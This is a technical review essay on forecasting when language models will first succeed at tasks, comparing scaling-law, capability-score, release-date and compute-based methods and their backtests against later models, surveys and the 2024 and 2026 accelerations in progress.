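The top 10% of models held out for testing were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the agent benchmark AgentBench, and GPT-4 on another agent benchmark, AgentBoard. The forecasts were accurate even though the models used for fitting performed much worse than the held-out ones. When the top 20% were held out on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low. With so few held-out models, all from two companies, it's hard to tell how much of the success at 10% was luck.

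The registered predictions are stronger evidence. The 20 newer models came from eight families and included Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The formulas accurately predicted performance on the four emergent tasks and gave reasonable forecasts on GSM8K when models wrote out their reasoning. When models answered directly, the forecasts were slightly inaccurate but still better than those based on compute.

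The registered formulas still used benchmark scores measured after each model's release, so their predictions weren't forecasts of unreleased models. The check was also easier than a first test, since the same formulas had already worked on the original held-out models. All 20 new models were base models, so the check didn't cover the two registered formulas for agents.

Ruan and colleagues also fitted new formulas for newer and harder benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (a set of varied reasoning tasks). To get more models above the floor in the fit set, they raised the cutoff for GPQA and MATH, apparently to two and three times the default. (The printed exponents would lower the cutoffs, which contradicts the text.) The forecasts were again reasonable and better than those based on compute.

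However, they chose benchmarks on which at least some existing open models did noticeably better than chance. This ruled out IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories. Leaving them out makes sense because the method needs successes to fit, but it means the new tests don't show how well the method works on the tasks where a forecast of the first success would be most useful.

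### Tests by other researchers

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) tested the same idea on a much larger scale, with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BBH. Kearns hid one task at a time and calculated five capability scores from the other 18. Kearns fitted on the 80% of models that did worst on the hidden task and held out the top 20%.

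Capability scores predicted performance better than model size did on all 19 tasks, with an average mean squared error of 1.47 versus 3.56 on a scale similar to log-odds. This is the best independent support for the method, though the test was slightly easier than Ruan and colleagues' because Kearns used all the models, including the held-out ones, to calculate the weights behind the capability scores.

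The error varied widely between tasks. It was 0.09 on questions about a table of penguins, but 5.5 on Web of Lies (working out who is telling the truth) and 10.1 on Temporal Sequences (working out when someone was free to go somewhere). Those two tasks accounted for more than half of the total error. A forecaster who saw only the weaker models would have had little warning about Web of Lies, because the error on those models was 0.53, well below the average of 0.91.

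Temporal Sequences depended strongly on a skill that, in Kearns's analysis, was mostly present in the largest models. That may explain the miss, since a fit on weaker models can't capture how a skill affects a task if hardly any of them have it. Kearns also tested a statistical model that accounts for measurement error and model size. It reduced the average error to 1.16, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

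Another version of the method works when most scores are missing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the possible scores were available. Two numbers per model were enough to reproduce most of the known scores, and the paper used this pattern to fill in the missing ones. To imitate real use, it predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from before each model's release plus five of that model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 percentage points.

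That is useful for a model scoring between 30% and 70%, especially since differences in testing software alone can shift a score by more than five points. It's much less useful for scores near zero. If earlier models scored 0% on a benchmark and the new one scores 4%, an error of 4.83 points is large enough to miss the first successes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, so their method can't be applied to a benchmark that very few models have been tested on.

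Patterns that hold among weak models can fail for strong ones, even within a single benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compared methods for estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 10% of the questions. Most of these methods use older models' results to choose informative questions or to decide how to weight each answer. When the methods were fitted to the weakest 50% or 70% of models and tested on the top 30%, nearly all did worse than averaging the model's scores on a random sample of questions. The exception was a method that uses a random sample to correct its predictions. Predicting performance on a new task should be harder, because the forecaster has none of the strong model's answers to that task.

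Results also depend on the period tested. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an AI judge that compared models' correct solutions had about one-fifth the error of a simple baseline, averaged across four subjects, for models from late 2025 and early 2026. When the researchers tested science and mathematics separately and went back to early 2024, the judge failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests.

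### Predicting a larger model before it exists

A developer who has trained small models can predict a new model's scores from its planned size and amount of training data, without needing any of its scores first. *Sloth* (2024) introduced formulas of this kind that share information across model families and benchmarks, and reported accurate predictions for large models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach and added prediction intervals.

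They describe each model by four skills, which roughly correspond to mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. A model's level in each skill is

skill = family effect + b₁ ln N + b₂ ln T + b₃ (ln N)(ln T),

where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. The family effect captures whatever a developer does better or worse than others with the same resources, and the forecaster estimates it from the smaller members of the family. The constants b₁, b₂ and b₃ differ between skills but are the same for all families. A logistic curve then converts the four skills into a benchmark score, with its lower end fixed at the score for guessing.

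Cai and colleagues fitted this model to leaderboard results for 285 models from 170 families. They held out larger models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, but kept smaller models from the same families in the fit set. Nearly all of the 95% prediction intervals contained the measured scores. Most intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR were wide, because scores on these benchmarks don't rise cleanly with size.

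For each test, they removed only the held-out model and related models of the same size. Large models from other developers stayed in the fit set, so the formula was fitted partly on models of that size. This kind of test suits a company that wants to catch up with its competitors by predicting how a larger version of its own model would perform. It provides little evidence about predictions for a model stronger than any that exists.

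### The best score at a given amount of compute

Compute may predict the best score that developers can reach even if it is a poor guide to a typical model. Zhang and colleagues studied this question under the name prescriptive scaling: given a compute budget for pretraining, how well could a model do after all the further training that developers usually add? Their upper boundary, which 98% of models should not exceed, is an S-shaped curve:

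boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

The curve starts at y₀, can rise to y₀ + L, and never falls as compute C increases. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted boundaries range from 42% on GPQA to 83% on IFEval.

Zhang and colleagues chose a 98% boundary over the highest score because single results can be misleading. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next-best models with the same base scored 36% and 8%. They didn't investigate the cause, but note that such jumps can come from training too closely on a benchmark or from leaked answers. Ignoring isolated results makes sense when planning a budget, but it is a drawback when forecasting the first success at a task. The first model to succeed is also an isolated result, and a 98% boundary will tend to rise only after several others have followed.

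The boundaries from one period mostly held in the next on four of the six benchmarks: BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On these, the share of later models at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose tolerance, because only 2% of models should score above the boundary and a two-point shortfall doubles that share. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a constant boundary that ignored compute.

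On MATH and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, too many newer models scored above the old boundaries, especially in the earliest of the three tests. Zhang and colleagues later evaluated about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The boundaries still held on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again on MATH, where several high-compute models from new families scored well above the boundary.

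In a separate fit, the boundary on MATH for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Since model size was fixed, the improvement must have come from other changes, such as more training data, better methods or more training on similar problems. A forecaster who had looked only at model size when the MATH boundary was near 3% would probably have concluded that success required a much larger model.

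An older version of the same leaderboard was also unstable. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods) jumped between the first two periods and then levelled off. By the third period, only MMLU scores still clearly improved with more compute. Among leading closed models whose compute is known or estimated, GPQA scores rose with compute, but scores on MATH and a mock mathematics competition did not.

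Post-training improved scores most on MATH and IFEval, and much less on the four benchmarks whose boundaries held. This plausibly explains why compute predicted the best scores well on those four but badly on MATH and IFEval, where developers were still finding better ways to train. Performance on agent tasks probably depends on post-training at least as much as mathematics does, so a boundary for those tasks based on compute alone could go out of date within months.

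## Do forecasts by release date hold up against later models?

A forecast based on release date can account for improvements in post-training, because later models usually benefit from new methods as well as more compute. It also doesn't require figures that companies keep secret. But the forecaster has to assume that progress will continue at its past rate. Pimpale and colleagues used backtests to compare forecasts based on release date with forecasts based on compute. They then published predictions of how AI agents would perform in January 2026, which readers can now check.

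### Six routes to a benchmark score

Each of the six routes starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two routes predict the benchmark score directly, by fitting a logistic curve to the best scores so far. The other four first predict a general capability score, then use it to predict the benchmark score. The capability score is either the principal component of the other benchmarks or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. An Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool.

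With t for the release date, z for the capability score and p for the benchmark score, a two-step route by date is

z = ct + d

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ez + f)))

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, but fitted the curve to all models, since they expected weak and strong models to share the same relationship between capability and score. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

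p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ec·t + ed + f))),

which is again a logistic curve in the release date. A two-step route therefore can't draw any shape that the direct route couldn't. Its advantage is in the data, because the steepness of the final curve is the product of c, the speed at which general capability has risen, and e, which every tested model helps to estimate. That is useful when only a few frontier models have taken the benchmark. The extra step doesn't help if every model has scored zero.

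### The backtest

The backtest used 38 open models released between March 2023 and September 2024. It had three expanding windows and covered six benchmarks (IFEval, BBH, GPQA, MuSR, MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems). The table shows the RMSE on frontier models, where 0.082 means 8.2 percentage points.

| Route | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 0.125 | 0.119 |
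| Through the Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Release date predicted scores better than compute did on both two-step routes and slightly worse on the direct one. But it is useful only for forecasting the frontier. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, strong and weak, the error was 0.146 using date and 0.102 using compute. Using a model's actual Elo rating reduced the error to 0.080, and using its actual principal component reduced it to 0.068, but forecasters can't measure either before the model exists.

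The frontier errors are based on very few results. On IFEval, BBH and MMLU-Pro, only three or four models in the test periods were at the frontier by date, including Llama 3 70B on all three. On MuSR, no later model beat the 51% that DeepSeek 67B had reached by January 2024, so that benchmark contributed at most one frontier result. With so few results, the 0.013 gap between the two best routes is too small to rank them.

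A forecast of no change, calculated from the published scores, has an error of roughly 0.06 to 0.10 on the same kind of frontier results, depending on how one averages over benchmarks and periods. The best of the six routes has an error of 0.082, which is inside that range, so the backtest does not clearly show that any route beats this baseline. This is partly because the test periods were so short that most scores had little time to change.

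Most of the scores were well above the floor. On GPQA, where guessing earns 25%, the best models rose only from 34% to 38% during the test periods, and a logistic curve that starts from zero doesn't account for guessing. The hardest MATH problems come closest to a case where every model fails. Of the 38 models, none released before Llama 3 scored above 7% on them. Llama 3 70B then scored 25%, and Qwen2-72B scored 38% less than two months later. A straight line through the log-odds of the earlier frontier scores predicts about 12% and 17%, so the actual odds of success were two to three times the predicted odds.

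Even that comparison depends on the grading. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest Elo rating of the group but scored 1% on the same problems. It came out after Qwen2-72B and almost certainly wasn't that much worse at mathematics. The grader probably failed to recognise its answers, and the same may be true of other models that scored near zero.

### The forecasts for January 2026

For agents, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark score from Elo, because many leading models had an Elo rating but lacked the benchmark results needed for a principal component. They made one set of forecasts for agents with a few simple tools and another for the best publicly known set-ups. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions) and RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems). On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code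 and 1 is the score of human experts.

Their best agents with simple tools had solved 34% of SWE-bench Verified and 20% of Cybench. The data included a few scores of zero, but all came from models with no Elo rating in the table, so they couldn't be used in the fit. The forecasts were therefore for scores that had already begun to rise.

In a survey about a year before the end of 2025, 421 people predicted what the best scores would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports the actual scores in its analysis of the survey, and these can also be used to check the formula's forecasts. The table shows the formula's forecasts for the best set-ups on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the only forecast for RE-Bench was for agents with little tuning.

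| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast by formula | Median human forecast | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

On the two benchmarks with matching set-ups, the formula's forecast was 6 percentage points too high on one and 16 too low on the other, Cybench. The errors in log-odds are 0.46 and −0.85, so the formula underestimated the odds of success on Cybench by a factor of about 2.3. This is a respectable result for extrapolating a year ahead, and slightly better than the median human forecast on both benchmarks.

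The forecasts for models with simple tools were 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. The scores in the table can't confirm or refute these forecasts, because a forecast for a basic set-up should be lower than the best score anyone achieves. A fair check would require testing late-2025 models with the same tools and limits.

The RE-Bench forecast was the least accurate. The formula predicted a score of 1 around December 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 about a year earlier, though on only five of the seven tasks. Part of the error may be because METR, which supplied the scores for the fit, had done little to get the best performance out of the agents. The 95% interval for reaching 1 included the actual date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that this is only weak evidence for the forecast.

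In Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary of the work, some of the researchers said that reasoning models might outperform even the forecasts for the best set-ups, because almost all their data came from models that did not use extra computation to reason before answering. That happened on Cybench but not on SWE-bench Verified.

### What human forecasters saw coming

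The survey's respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld (computer-use tasks) and Cybench. Epoch AI suspects, based on the respondents' written reasons, that some Cybench forecasters hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and that others expected companies to hide high scores on a cybersecurity test.

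Respondents could also give 80% intervals. The share of these that contained the true score ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This looks like good calibration, but it rests on only five outcomes, however many people took part, because all the intervals for a benchmark are checked against the same score.

On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was near zero, at 2%, when the survey began. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for its o3 model. The median forecast before that news was around 30% below the final score, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. Most of the correction came from seeing scores start to rise. The 24% figure was itself uncertain, since Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%.

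Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made ten predictions in January 2026 that are closer to forecasts of a first success. They came in five pairs. Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Cotra scored the predictions in mid-August in a post for Planned Obsolescence (2026).

AI had clearly done two of the five easier tasks. One system had finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might, and several had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, after every model failed the hardest problem at the 2025 contest. AI had probably also done a third task, making a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. It could not yet make a coherent four-minute film, but seemed on track to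 do so.

AI had still not done four of the five harder tasks: planning a wedding, making a festival-quality film, writing a first-rate text game and matching a top player at Slay the Spire 2. The fifth was to write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions. Cotra wasn't sure they could write up the results unaided, but counted the prediction as beaten "in spirit".

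If the probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. With four and a half months left, it had completed three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, so the probabilities may have been about right or slightly too low. Cotra's impression, which is not based on a calculation, is that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted overall. The pace was uneven, with mathematics far ahead of the forecast and logistics about on schedule. Cotra also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

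### When the rate of progress changes

Forecasts by date have a weakness that none of these scores measures well. If progress speeds up after the cutoff, the error keeps growing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this on a much longer record than any one benchmark provides. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, assuming that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

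where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. Because models share benchmarks, the fit can place GPT-2 and GPT-5 on one scale even though no useful test suits both.

Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to data from before September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model. They deliberately chose roughly the worst possible cutoff, so the test shows how a change of method can make a forecast inaccurate, but not how often that happens.

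The best fit to the whole record with one change of slope has capability growing by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. A forecaster who had kept to the old slope would have been 0.337 units too low after a year, which is nearly a full year's progress at the old rate. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the predicted length of task an AI can complete would be too short by a factor of about 3.5. On a benchmark where α is 5 (an invented value), the actual odds of success would be 5.4 times the forecast odds. A model forecast to score 1% would then score about 5%, so a small test expected to show no successes could easily show several.

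In simulations with moderate noise, the method of Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories that contained no change. In the real data, the measured acceleration was 1.95-fold, so a rule that required a doubling would not have flagged it.

Ho and colleagues think their scale also overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because most scores on them are near the floor, where the curve is flat. A forecast that combined an overestimated difficulty with a steady rise in capability would date the first successes too late, even if the rate of progress never changed.

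Most other measures also show an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in its capability index in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. (The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time.) Of the four metrics in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, only the one built on WeirdML V2 was fitted best by a single straight line, with no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. A forecast for an unusual task could therefore be wrong if it assumes an acceleration that didn't occur on that task.

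METR originally forecast that time horizons would double every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared this forecast with four leading models from 2025, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that each reached its predicted task length one to three months early. At the forecast growth rate, this means their time horizons were 10–35% longer than predicted, which is a small error. But a later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time for recent models at only about 3.5 months. A forecast can be close to this year's level even when its growth rate is off by a factor of two. If that difference in rates lasted another year, it would make the actual horizon about 3.3 times the predicted one.

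Some of the apparent change in rate may come from the measuring scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon while models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range would rise too steeply.

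The frontier trend also combines the trends of different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and the frontier followed whichever company was ahead. If so, the frontier did not speed up twice, and a forecaster who counted two successive doublings would overestimate its current rate.

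### The break of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

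This change in rate matters a lot for predicting first successes from loss. The emergence law of Snell and colleagues gives the loss at which an ability should appear, and turning that into a date requires a forecast of the loss. Suppose an ability appears at a loss 0.1 below the February 2026 level on OpenAI's scale. It would arrive about four and a half years later at the old rate, but less than eight months later at the new one. The 0.1-nat tolerance in Snell and colleagues' backtest is on a different scale because it was measured on different text, but a tolerance of about that size can evidently shift the predicted date by months or years.

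Commentators disagree about how far to trust the new slope. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sharp fall came from applying two years of research at once as it caught up. If so, the rate should slow again once the backlog is gone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, which fits gw's account. It also mentions two doubts about the measurement: OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the sample of held-out text was small. Neither would easily explain a break in 2026, two years after the tokenizer changed.

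Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes later models better. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), who publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's loss therefore showed almost no sign of the 2024 acceleration.

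Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the 2026 break appears in OpenAI's loss but not in Epoch AI's capability index or the MCI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues use the MCI in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Whatever the cause, loss can fall steeply while benchmark scores rise steadily, so a forecaster can't assume that a break in one measure will also appear in the other.

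Separate evidence points to faster progress at Anthropic, where METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't test the estimate properly.

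In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, professional forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the acceleration very unexpected. In August, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. A forecast that moves this far in three months depends heavily on the latest estimate of the slope, which is based on about a year of data.

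### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

The Remote Labor Index illustrates this for a score that starts near zero. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about a 27-fold increase in the odds of success.

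A growth rate can't be estimated from one score, so a forecaster in October 2025 who had only the 2.5% would have needed to take a rate from other data. The survey's benchmarks are an obvious source, since each covers about a year. The table multiplies the odds at 2.5% by the growth in odds on each benchmark during 2025.

| Source of the growth rate | Growth in odds during 2025 | Forecast for the Remote Labor Index a year later |
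|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.5-fold | 8% |
| OSWorld | 8.2-fold | 17% |
| Cybench | 8.5-fold | 18% |
| FrontierMath | 34-fold | 46% |

The forecasts range from 8% to 46%, and the best one comes from FrontierMath, the only benchmark that also started near 2%. This single match, found after the event, is weak evidence that forecasters should borrow from other benchmarks near the floor. FrontierMath's growth also includes a sudden jump when o3 appeared, which nobody could have counted on seeing again.

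The accuracy of the forecasts depends almost as much on which model they are compared with as on which slope is used. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%. The forecasts borrowed from OSWorld and Cybench would have been close to those two scores, but less than half of Claude Fable 5.2's.

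## How does knowledge of the outcome leak into a backtest?

A forecaster who prefers FrontierMath's growth rate because it turned out to fit the Remote Labor Index is using hindsight, and holding out the stronger models doesn't prevent this. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about investment strategies tested on past prices. Any experienced researcher knows how markets behaved in the held-out years and may build that knowledge into a strategy, "consciously or not".

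Information counts as a leak only if a real forecaster would not have had it. Ruan and colleagues' formulas need the stronger model's scores on easier benchmarks. An evaluator who already has the model can get those scores, but a developer who hasn't trained it yet can't, so using them is a leak only when the backtest simulates the developer's forecast.

### Tasks that stronger models had already solved

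Snell and colleagues tested their emergence law on four benchmarks that larger models had solved, and Ruan and colleagues took their four main tasks from a list of known emergent abilities. This choice makes sense because a predicted emergence point can only be checked against an actual one. But a test that includes only solved tasks can't show how often a method predicts success that doesn't happen.

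In an invented example, every model in the fit set fails all of 100 tasks, and a stronger model then solves 20 of them. Method A predicts many successes, and method B predicts fewer.

| Forecaster | Successes predicted among the 20 solved tasks | Successes predicted among the 80 unsolved tasks | Share of predicted successes that came true | Correct on all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 18 | 40 | 31% | 58% |
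| Method B | 14 | 4 | 78% | 90% |
| Always predicts success | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Always predicts failure | 0 | 0 | none predicted | 80% |

On the 20 solved tasks alone, A would score 90% and B 70%, but always predicting success would score 100%. On all 100 tasks, A does worse than always predicting failure. A safety evaluator might still prefer A because it misses only two successes while B misses six, but the evaluator would need to know that most of A's predictions of success are wrong.

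Selecting tasks that are already solved also reveals roughly where the emergence point lies. Snell and colleagues could measure a true elbow only on tasks where their larger models' performance rose. This helps explain why guessing a point just beyond the strongest fitted model might have passed on two of their benchmarks.

The remedy is to use only the fitted models' scores to list every task they all fail, and then to test the whole list or a random sample of it. The sample has to be large, because a random 20 of the 100 above would include only about four solved tasks. A task that stays unsolved is evidence only against forecasts of early success.

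### Do smooth metrics make emergence disappear?

The best-known dispute about hindsight concerns the choice of metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden jumps come from strict scoring rules. They suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

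p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises gradually. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, two possible metrics are

accuracy ≈ p^L

token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

The edit distance is roughly the number of wrong tokens. If four models have a 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 probability of getting each token of a five-token answer right (invented values), the expected number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Accuracy, which requires all five tokens to be right, rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The weakest model would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

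The accuracy is exp(−L(N/c)^α), the law Hu and colleagues used for tiny pass rates. The smooth metric and repeated sampling therefore rest on the same assumption. Under that assumption, a forecaster could keep the strict metric by collecting enough attempts.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on GPT-3 family models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy rose sharply as the models grew when the answer had four or five digits. Edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved smoothly. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest model was more accurate than chance.

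They then found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher had identified by hand in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two strict metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. On some tasks where LaMDA, a family of Google models, seemed to gain an ability suddenly, the jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. They could also produce jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

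The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two metrics are. If nearly every task in the collection used one of them, most real jumps would appear under them too. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also objects to the formula used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% produce a value of 85/10 = 8.5, which the survey puts below the threshold for emergence, even though the rise from 20% to 90% is plainly a jump.

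A more serious objection is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight of these improved from the start. On the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and their two Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and less training, all stayed close to chance on those four benchmarks. A forecaster who had only these 28 would have had to fit on models that all fail.

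On MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the correct option. It stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only towards the value for giving each of four options a probability of 25%:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model can get closer to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses, without knowing any more answers. Someone who extrapolated that smooth improvement would have been measuring confidence rather than knowledge.

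Other evidence supports this conclusion. The 2025 survey lists modular arithmetic, the periodic table, French–English translation and phonetic transliteration as tasks that jump even under continuous metrics. Zhao and colleagues scored their small addition models by the highest loss on any single token of the answer, a continuous measure, and the runs still split into two clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary. These statistics describe the text a model produces, though, so they are of little use for predicting when it will solve a task.

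The two sides are partly discussing different benchmarks. Strict scoring explains the arithmetic results well but the MMLU results poorly. Even on MMLU, a flat average may hide changes within groups of questions, as Wu and Lo found when they separated easy questions from hard ones.

### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found a reason why a smooth metric may not help on multiple-choice questions. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute.

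On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. A multiple-choice score depends only on the listed options, so the next step divides the correct option's probability by the total for all of them. This reduced the share of questions with such a high correlation to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

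To predict a multiple-choice score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the correct option from 2% to 4%, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 1% to 6%. If the other options get almost no probability, the correct option's share falls from 67% to 40%, and a right answer becomes a wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think it might be possible to predict the wrong options, since probabilities for correct and incorrect options tend to move together as compute grows, but they did not show that this works.

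This also weakens the case for the Brier score as a general solution. It removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, but the average curve can look smooth while results on individual questions remain hard to predict.

### Could anyone have named the metric in advance?

A forecaster could have chosen the log-probability of the correct answer as a metric before seeing any results, because it's closely related to what models are trained to predict and applies in the same way to every task that has a reference answer. Token edit distance is also a natural choice for addition, where each digit can be right or wrong separately. It makes less sense for guessing a film from emojis, since a wrong title can share most of its letters with the right one. For a long cyberattack, there may be no reference answer to compare with.

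Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived from their theory that edit distance should improve smoothly, then checked whether it did. But they picked arithmetic because it was already a prominent example of emergence. They also didn't fit a curve to the smaller models and predict the largest, which is harder than showing that a metric was smooth.

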